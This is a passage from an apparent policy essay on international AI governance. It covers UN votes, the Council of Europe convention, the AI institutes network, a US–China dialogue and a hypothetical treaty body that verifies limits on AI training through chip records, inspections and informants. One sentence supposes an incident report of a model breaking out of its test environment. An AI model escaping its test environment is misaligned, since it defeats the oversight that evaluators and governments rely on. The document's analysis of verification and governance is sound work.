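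The dispute continued in September, when an American representative told the Security Council that he opposed global governance of AI, according to the Russian technology site CNews. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for limits and close cooperation, and accused certain major powers of trying to preserve their lead through monopoly.

In November a Russian draft resolution on AI governance split the members differently. It would affirm the UN's role in discussing civilian AI and address support for the panel and the Dialogue. A General Assembly committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), or 42 according to Kommersant. The full General Assembly was due to consider it in December.

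This time the European Union, Britain, Japan and Canada voted with the United States. The EU, which had supported the panel in February, objected that the draft was an attempt to influence the review of digital policy before members had discussed it. Canada said its objections were mainly procedural. Mexico voted in favour but asked members to respect the existing mandates of both bodies. A vote against a text that praises a body is therefore poor evidence that a state opposes the body.

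Funding is a further difficulty. The resolution provides staff support from existing UN resources and invites voluntary contributions, so neither body has a separate assessed contribution that the United States could withhold. But US arrears to the UN's regular budget reduce the resources available for everything, including the panel. Zambia abstained in November because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the second Dialogue.

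### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention requires parties to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It had ten signatories on the first day, including Britain, Israel, the European Union and the United States, then under President Biden. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine signed in 2025.

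The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It did not have the required ratifications by the end of 2025. No particular country has to ratify it, so neither the United States nor any other signatory can delay its entry into force alone.

The United States and several other governments did not want the convention to impose the same duties on private companies as on public authorities, and negotiators made a concession to them before anyone signed. Under Article 3, a party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, it can either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks.

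The convention directly covers police use of face recognition software. If a supermarket chain uses a program to choose among job applicants, the government can rely on existing employment law instead, provided that this addresses the risks and the government declares how it will use that law. Critics called this choice a loophole. The convention also excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect national security.

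As with Part XI, the other states changed the text before they knew whether the United States would ratify. The United States signed in 2024, and four months later a president far more hostile to AI rules took office. Its signature imposes only the interim duty, which ends if the United States renounces the convention.

Only states that have ratified the convention belong to its Conference of the Parties, whereas signing is enough for a seat on the test ban commission. The United States has only signed, so its diplomats could at most attend as observers, if the parties admitted them.

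The first parties will have considerable influence because they must adopt the Conference's rules of procedure by consensus. They could allow a vote when consensus fails. If they don't, opponents may be able to block a later attempt to add one, as they could with rule 42 of the climate convention. Amendments to the AI convention need acceptance by every party, so the United States could, if it ratified, stop any amendment, including one that tightened the rule on private companies.

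States that took no part in the negotiations, such as China, can join only after the convention is in force, by invitation and with the parties' unanimous consent. The existing parties can therefore keep out a state that wants to obstruct them. The rule also makes it unlikely that the United States and China will settle their differences through the convention.

### The institutes that stopped talking about safety

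The network of AI institutes has dealt with disagreement mostly by changing how it describes its work. Governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to form the network, and it first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. The members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. Most had set up or were planning public institutes to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities.

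The institutes compare methods and run joint tests. In the first, American, British and Singaporean staff examined Llama 3.1, a downloadable language model from the American company Meta, to learn how much differences in procedure affected the results. Later tests covered several languages and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. No institute can order another government to restrict a model, so a member gives up no authority by taking part.

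Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and focused it more on crime and national security. In June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its tasks now include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. In December the members of the institutes' international network renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

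The network dropped "safety" from its name, but the United States remained a member. Supporters of shared technical work can count this as a success, because the network survived after a government that disliked its original purpose took office. The change also looks like a dilution of that purpose, although the network had no binding rules to weaken. The new name is accurate enough for joint tests, but it would also suit work that has nothing to do with preventing harm. The tests that members choose to run will be better evidence than the name of whether the network still serves its original purpose.

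China and Russia do not belong to the network. Its members are mostly American allies and partners, so their cooperation is weak evidence about whether rivals could do the same work.

### The OECD partnership

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted principles on AI in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The principles, which are not legally binding, call for AI that is transparent, secure and accountable. In July 2024 the OECD merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada had promoted. The combined partnership had 44 members, including some countries outside the OECD, such as India and Brazil, but not China or Russia.

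The United States initially objected to the French and Canadian partnership. The first Trump administration feared it would lead to regulation that slowed American companies, and stayed out while the other G7 members supported it. The United States joined in 2020, presenting the partnership as a way for democracies to counter China's approach to AI. Joining was easy because the partnership had no power to regulate, and rivalry with China gave the administration a reason to do so.

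Members work by consensus, but the OECD's rules can let them proceed without a reluctant member. If a member abstains from a decision of the OECD's governing council, the decision applies to the others but not to that member. The result resembles a small separate tier, created without a new treaty. A member can still block a decision by voting against it, so this method works only if the objector is willing to be left out.

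### Two descriptions of one dialogue

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Washington in September 2026 to talk directly about AI. The White House said they had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). It also said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" suggests something fake. Chinese state media had used the ordinary term for the talks before the summit, as in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

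The difference in names matters because the two governments seem to want different things. Xi Jinping said in Washington that AI's development must remain "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump emphasized the American lead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead doesn't open up its technology to others. But both accounts included the incident channel, the most concrete part of the agreement.

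The White House promised another exchange by November, when Trump was due to visit Shenzhen for a summit of Pacific economies. Before the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists his aims as avoiding misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and warning each other directly of serious incidents. These remarks describe plans for Shenzhen and don't show what the meeting achieved.

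In February the American government refused to give authority to a UN body that authoritarian states might influence. Seven months later it agreed to exchange warnings with China, the most powerful of those states. The two positions are compatible because in a bilateral dialogue the United States cannot be outvoted, other countries have no say, and either side can end the talks. The American objection at the UN seems to be more about who holds authority over AI than about contact with China.

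### How the United States behaves on the five measures

The United States takes part in or helped negotiate all these bodies, and it has objected to several, so its conduct is the most useful to compare.

| Measure | UN panel and Dialogue | Council of Europe convention | Network of institutes | OECD partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attends | Debates and votes on both in the General Assembly | Helped negotiate; no seat in the Conference without ratifying | Remained a member after the change of name | Member since 2020 |
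| Pays | No separate dues; in arrears to the UN's regular budget | Owes nothing before ratifying | No assessed contribution | Owes general OECD dues |
| Supplies data or services | Two Americans serve, but not for their government | No duty yet | Joint tests and technical staff | Experts and policy information |
| Refrains from blocking | Let the 2025 resolution pass; forced a vote in 2026 | Pressed for flexibility on private companies | No public sign of a blocked decision | Stayed out at first; no later public sign of a block |
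| Follows the disputed rule | There is no binding rule | Only the interim duty of a signatory | There is no binding rule | The principles are voluntary |

The US–China dialogue is too new to include in this comparison. It has no budget or binding rules, and its value will depend almost entirely on whether each government gives the other useful information.

The last row limits what we can conclude from this record. A state that refuses the test ban treaty may still pay for the commission's stations and admit its technicians, so its cooperation requires money and access. A government that sends a delegate to Geneva for two days gives up almost nothing. If it keeps attending, that may only mean that leaving would be more trouble.

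It is just as hard to observe whether a state that could block work it opposes would choose not to. The United States could not have vetoed the UN panel, and no other member has yet asked the institutes' network to adopt a rule that the United States opposes. The Council of Europe convention comes closest to the earlier cases because it has signatories and, once in force, will have parties in the strict sense. But its Conference excludes signatories that have not ratified, so it will not show how a state behaves when it can block work under a treaty it has refused to ratify.

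### Whether the habits would last

The opposing reading is that low-stakes cooperation matters because governments can build on it before they have a serious dispute. Technical staff learn one another's methods and agree on common measurements. When a dispute over binding rules begins, they already have colleagues to call and work that their governments find useful. If governments waited for a treaty, they would be starting this work when trust is lowest.

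The history of the test ban supports this argument. In 1976, twenty years before the treaty, governments set up a Group of Scientific Experts in Geneva to study how they could exchange data on earthquakes and underground explosions. Its members, who included Americans and Soviets, ran three large trials, the last of which began in 1995 with a prototype data centre near Washington. The commission in Vienna adopted much of their design, and the United States kept taking part in the monitoring after the Senate rejected the treaty.

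The AI institutes have less experience than the seismologists did of working with members that disagree. Their joint tests began in November 2024, and the two governments most likely to clash over binding AI rules do not test models together. The seismologists also had a clear common task, since every government wanted to detect other countries' explosions. AI institutes often depend on companies for access to unreleased models, and both the companies and their governments may regard the results as commercial or military secrets.

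The American institute kept working with foreign partners after Trump took office, which is some evidence that the habits can outlast a change of government. But a government can easily redirect such work. The Commerce Department changed the institute's name and purpose without needing a vote in Congress or any other country's consent. Monitoring stations are harder to redirect, because they keep recording the same signals even if the government renames them.

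The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could be a better test of cooperation than the meetings held so far, because reporting a serious failure would expose a weakness to a rival. A government that made such a report during a quarrel over trade or AI rules would be accepting a disadvantage in order to cooperate.

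## How the arrangements could work in an AI oversight body

No existing AI body can limit what a government or company trains. Researchers have designed bodies that could, and have written at length about members' duties and countries that refuse to join. They have written much less about a country that takes part in some of the work and rejects the rest, as the United States has done in Vienna.

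### What the proposals leave open

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed design, a complete treaty text, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task. Their treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations). Runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.

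An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with only the United States and China as members at first. It would decide by consensus, with no fallback vote, and either member could veto decisions by the technical staff. The two countries would pay the whole regular budget. Other parties could recommend amendments, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the Council agreed on it, so those parties could be bound by changes they had not accepted. The United States rejected Part XI of the Law of the Sea Convention partly because a majority could have bound it in a similar way.

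The Council would also need consensus to order a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice. The draft does not exclude the suspected country from that decision. The United States and China, but no other party, could therefore veto inspections of their own data centres. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to watch each other with their intelligence services as well.

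Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the treaty. If there was credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence, parties could sabotage or bomb its data centres as a last resort. A party that wanted to withdraw would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its larger groups of chips before it left.

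The draft has no clause on reservations, which let a state ratify a treaty but exempt itself from part of it. Under the general law of treaties, a state can usually make any reservation that would not defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A reservation against inspections would probably fail that test, since the preamble makes the agreement's stability depend on verification. A state that had signed but not ratified would presumably count as an outsider and lose its supply of chips, even if it kept to the limit.

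Scher and colleagues suggest a middle position only for Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, and it could accept AI inspections in the same way. Another government that cannot ratify could in principle make a similar arrangement.

The idea of enforcing AI standards through trade comes from *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposed an International AI Organization to certify countries whose regulators enforce minimum standards. Certified countries would refuse products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialized chips. Aviation already works somewhat like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if the country's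 safety oversight falls short of international standards.

Certification might suit a government that rejects foreign inspectors, because its own regulator would deal with its companies. The organization would not need special treaty powers, although each country would still need domestic laws to enforce the trade rules. But the proposal covers only civilian AI, so a certified country could have a military project without disclosing it.

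Trager and colleagues leave the voting rule open. They mention weighted votes, permanent seats and consensus as ways to give powerful states enough influence that they would take part. A country that met only some of the standards would presumably get no certificate. The organization could instead grade countries, as the Financial Action Task Force does by putting countries with weak money-laundering controls on a grey or black list.

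In the strongest version, a country would have to enforce the trade rules to keep its own certificate. A state would then be punished unless governments acted together to spare it, whereas punishment usually requires them to act together. The weakness is that a single country with a large market could leave and prompt others to follow.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would give the main decision to national AI safety institutes, which would set a threshold, examine larger models during development and judge whether any posed an unacceptable risk. Governments would then have to ensure that work on the dangerous ones paused. The proposed treaty would have to include both the United States and China, but it has no rule for disagreements between their institutes and no terms for a state that would accept the evaluations but refuse the pause. The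 institutes are also hardly neutral, since a government can redirect its own, as the Trump administration did in 2025.

Arms control provides a real example of partial acceptance. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia suspended its participation the following February. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits, but the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. The limits stayed in place but were much harder to check, and the treaty was due to expire in 2026. The joint commission that handled disputes worked by consensus, so it could not overrule Russia.

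### One body and four states

Suppose a treaty creates an AI body that collects reports of serious incidents, develops common methods for evaluating models and verifies a limit on training. Four states respond differently. The party, with 40% of the world's AI chips, has ratified the treaty and accepts all three functions. The signatory, with 45%, has signed but rejects inspections. The observer, with 10%, attends meetings, and the outsider, with 5%, stays away. A signature is enough for a seat, as it is in Vienna, so the party and the signatory decide together by consensus.

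| State | Decides? | Incident reports | Evaluation methods | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Yes | Sends them | Shares its methods and runs joint tests | Declares its training runs and admits inspectors |
| Signatory | Yes | Sends them | Shares its methods and runs joint tests | Declares its training runs, but nobody can check on site |
| Observer | No | May volunteer them | May join a test if invited | Declares nothing |
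| Outsider | No | Sends none | Can use whatever the body publishes | Declares nothing |

Inspectors can reach 40% of the chips. For another 45%, the body relies on the signatory's own statements, and for the remaining 15% it has only what other states can find out from abroad.

The budget is 100, of which the party owes 78 and the signatory 22. Inspections take 15% of spending. If the signatory withholds only its share of the inspection costs, the gap is 15% of 22, or 3.3. The party can cover this by paying 81.3 instead of 78. Otherwise the inspectors have 11.7 to spend instead of 15.

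The body could survive either outcome, as the test ban commission did when the United States funded only some of its work. If a signatory stopped paying altogether, the body would lose 22 percent of its budget.

Access for inspectors is probably a bigger problem than money. The party in this example has to admit them, which no member of the test ban commission has to do yet. Its companies and parliament will ask why foreigners may enter its data centres when the signatory, which has more chips, admits nobody. The party may well shut inspectors out too, as the United States did in response to Russia under New START. The inspections that selective funding was meant to pay for would then stop.

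Members who wanted to keep the technical work separate could accept this and continue with incident reports and joint tests, which would have some value even without a limit on training. For instance, a report that a model had broken out of its test environment would help other governments whatever they thought of inspections. Evaluation methods are closer to the dispute, because a test for dangerous abilities also suggests which models a government should stop. The signatory could use its seat to keep the tests vague.

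Changing the treaty would mean replacing foreign inspectors with checks the signatory could accept. The signatory's own regulator might inspect the data centres while the body audited the regulator. Scher and colleagues would also allow more automatic monitoring and fewer visits at sensitive sites. If the signatory then ratified, some form of checking would cover 85% of the chips. But a government that was hiding its own project would be unlikely to let its regulator expose it. The treaty could at least avoid the gamble of Part XI by offering lighter checks only to states that had already ratified.

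Under a separate tier, a protocol would cover the limit and the inspections, and the wider body would handle incident reports and evaluation methods. The signatory could no longer object to the inspectors' manual or budget. It would owe 18.7 instead of 22, so there would be no arrears to dispute. But the tier would begin with a single member, and that member would restrict its own training while a rival with more chips did not.

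The party would want other states to join before the limit took effect. If the protocol required members with 50% of the world's chips, the party and the observer could bring it into force together. If it required 60%, they would need the signatory, because adding the outsider would bring them to only 55%. The signatory could then bargain as Russia did over Kyoto. Trade rules might persuade the observer to join, provided the party controlled enough of the market or the chip supply. Such rules would put less pressure on a signatory that could make its own chips.

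Taking away the signatory's veto achieves little when only two states vote, because a two-thirds majority of two votes requires both. The party could outvote the signatory two to one only if the observer ratified the treaty and voted with it. They could then order an inspection, but the signatory would have no duty to admit the inspectors. If the signatory left in protest, the body would lose 22 from its budget, along with the signatory's incident reports and its declarations about 45% of the chips. Votes would be more useful for work that members can do without the signatory's help, such as buying satellite images or publishing a warning.

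| Approach | Who decides on inspections | What the signatory pays | Chips that inspectors cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate the technical work | Party and signatory, by consensus | 18.7 | 60%, or all of them if the party stops inspections too |
| Change the treaty | Party and signatory, by consensus | 22, if it ratifies | 15%, with lighter checks in the signatory |
| Create a separate tier | Members of the tier | 18.7 | 60%, or 50% if the observer joins |
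| Remove the veto | Party and observer, by majority | 22, or nothing if it leaves | 50% |

In principle, the separate tier fits this dispute best, because the signatory objects to only one of the body's three jobs. Whether it would work depends on how long the party could tolerate a limit that did not bind its main rival. The party's tolerance would depend on how much it could learn about the rival's training without inspectors.

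### What other states can see from abroad

A state cannot hide a large nuclear explosion from foreign seismometers, but training an AI model produces no comparable signal. A data center can switch the same chips from running an existing chatbot, which the treaty allows, to training a forbidden model without looking any different from outside.

Chip records come closest to a substitute, because they depend on the countries that supply the chips rather than the country that uses them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce these processors, and two or three firms dominate the market for the special memory the chips use. Authorities in a few places could therefore record most sales without asking the buyers' governments.

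The records would miss smuggled chips and chips a country makes for itself, as China increasingly does. They would be patchy for chips sold before tracking began. They also show who has the chips but not how the chips are used. Even so, Scholefield and colleagues rate customs and financial data as the most feasible way to verify an agreement, ahead of remote sensing and inspections. They rate monitoring devices built into the chips as the least feasible.

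Satellites can photograph a large data centre, infrared images can show its heat, and electricity data can show how much power it uses. These methods help less with smaller sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with the equivalent of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They calculate that 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations. The other times in the table are based on the same assumptions and ignore the losses from linking many chips.

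| H100 chips in one place | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How easily others could find them |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | With difficulty |
| 100 | 4 months | Probably with difficulty |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Fairly easily |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easily |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips could break the limit in less than two weeks, and nobody knows whether other countries would notice it. Including cooling, the site would need roughly a megawatt of electricity, about as much as many factories use. A site with 10,000 chips is easier to find, but finding it doesn't prove that anyone there has broken the rules.

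Negotiators could set the limit on AI computation at a level that outsiders have a better chance of checking. The nuclear powers did this in 1963, when they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which were hard to detect. A site with 10,000 H100s could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a month. If that were the limit, a project with 1,000 hidden H100s would need ten months to exceed it, which would give other governments more time to find the project.

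The drawback would be a limit 25 times looser than the one Scher and colleagues want. That limit would also be above the 10²⁵ operations at which EU law classes a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. However, experts disagree widely about the right figure. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulation at thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations.

AI oversight has an advantage over nuclear test monitoring. Seismometers detect a test only after it has happened, but chip sales and construction can show months in advance that a country is acquiring the means to break a limit. Other governments would have time to ask questions or stop deliveries before any forbidden training began.

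### What inspectors could add

With the host's consent, verifiers could learn what the chips are doing. Inspectors and cameras could watch the site while instruments measured its power use, heat and network traffic. The operator could declare each job, and inspectors could rerun some of them to check the results. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so slow cables would make large training runs impractical while still allowing finished models to run.

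Monitoring devices inside the chips might eventually replace some of these visits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop devices that could resist tampering by a capable government. They expect that fitting the devices to chips already in use could take another one or two years. They think that until then, inspectors would have to stay on site or the chips would have to be switched off.

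These methods would help the body deal with the party, but not with a signatory that rejects inspections. That signatory might accept devices in place of inspectors, since a sealed instrument collects less information about a building than a foreign engineer does. The signatory would still have to trust that the device sent only the agreed data, and the other members would have to trust that nobody had tampered with it.

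Informants can sometimes supply the missing information. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and defectors revealed that the Soviet Union had developed biological weapons in breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Because that convention has no inspectors, Wasil and colleagues take the Soviet case as a warning about treaties that rely on members' own reports.

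A secret AI project would also need skilled people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps only hundreds are crucial. Their treaty would require parties to protect informants from retaliation and offer them asylum. These protections might deter a government from starting a secret project, but nobody can rely on an informant coming forward in time.

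### Rules for a technology that keeps changing

Unlike a limit on the size of nuclear explosions, a limit on AI training becomes weaker as researchers find better methods. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. If that continued, in a little over four years 16 chips could train a model as capable as those at today's limit in about a week, using 10²² operations instead of 10²⁴.

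A consensus body's rules can easily become outdated. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology, decides by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the arrangement's control lists. In an AI body, a state that disliked the limit would not have to attack it openly, because it could object to each revision until the limit was out of date.

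Scher and colleagues partly solve this by letting the head of the technical staff tighten the limit immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Since the Council needs consensus, either the United States or China could make the change lapse by withholding approval, just as China and Russia ended the rule that spread out the krill catch in the Antarctic.

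Negotiators could prevent an opponent from vetoing reductions in the limit by writing them into the treaty. The limit might fall each year to a third of its previous value, from 10²⁴ to about 3.3 × 10²³ and then 1.1 × 10²³, unless members agreed by consensus to stop the reductions. An opponent that withheld consensus would then leave the stricter limit in force. If methods improved more slowly than expected, however, a single state could hold everyone to a needlessly strict limit, and some members might leave as a result.

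Scher and colleagues would also ban much of the research that makes training more efficient. That would slow the erosion of the limit among parties, but a state that rejected the ban could continue the research. This is a serious objection to the separate tier in particular, because research done outside the tier would weaken a limit that only its members obeyed.

A training limit also does little about existing models. Scher and colleagues focused on training because the models of August 2025 did not clearly seem able to advance AI research much on their own. The more of that research finished models can do, the more inspectors would also need to know what those models are used for, which is harder to check than training.

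### Two governments and many companies

The test ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. A limit on AI training might work for a time with far fewer, because the United States and China are home to most of the leading AI companies. Members of a smaller group can more easily agree and monitor one another, and each government would know which rival it had to persuade.

The disadvantage is that no other country could replace the United States or China. Kyoto continued without the United States, but Scher and colleagues roughly estimated in 2025 that if American companies paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That estimate could be far off. Even so, a limit that one of the two countries rejected would soon restrict only the other. Smaller countries have some leverage through the chip supply, but under the draft treaty they would have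 no vote on how to use it.

Private companies add a further difficulty. Governments carried out nuclear tests themselves, whereas companies train most of the largest AI models and own the chips and the results. A state that ratified the treaty would still have to make its companies comply. A company could also split its work between countries, with an engineer in one operating chips in another for an owner in a third. The Metals Company has used subsidiaries in several countries to work under rival seabed regimes.

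Governments already supervise private firms closely when they think the danger is great enough. The United States, for example, stations two federal inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Scher and colleagues would leave data centres in private hands under that kind of supervision. Companies that rent out computing power could also check their customers' identities and refuse anyone without a licence, which would extend oversight to many smaller developers.

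The role of companies might even make partial cooperation easier. A developer in the signatory's territory could voluntarily report incidents to the body if its government allowed it. If certified countries refused uncertified products, a developer that exports would also have a reason to lobby its government for ratification, a form of pressure that seismic monitoring does not create.

### Results too sensitive to share

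The test ban commission sends its data to every signatory and lets them judge what it shows, but an AI body could not do this so easily. If a test showed that a model can help design a biological weapon, sharing the result with the questions and answers might help someone build one. Rivals would also learn from the results how advanced a company's model was.

The United States once rejected a proposal for verification under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared the checks would expose its companies' secrets. Trager and colleagues warn that countries with less advanced industries might use a monitoring body to learn technical secrets, as some are believed to have done through the IAEA.

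Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors from taking data away and would normally give other parties only summaries of test results. However, the technical staff would have to pass everything they received to both the United States and China. This might satisfy the two governments that matter most to the treaty, but a third country would have to accept that both could see what inspectors had found in its data centres.

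Members of a more cautious body could share their testing methods but keep most of the results to themselves. Each national institute would test the models developed in its own country and tell the others only whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold. The others would have to trust that report. Members could build some of that trust by having every institute test the same freely available model, as the existing network has done, and comparing the results. If two institutes disagreed about that model, they would have little reason to trust each other's reports on models that only one of them could test.

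Even an honest report of test results would prove less than a clear seismic record does. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's score, and nobody can test for every danger in advance. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A signatory could therefore report truthfully that its tests had found nothing and still not convince the other members. A test that did find a dangerous ability would be stronger evidence, but the signatory's own institute would find it, and its government would decide whether to tell anyone.
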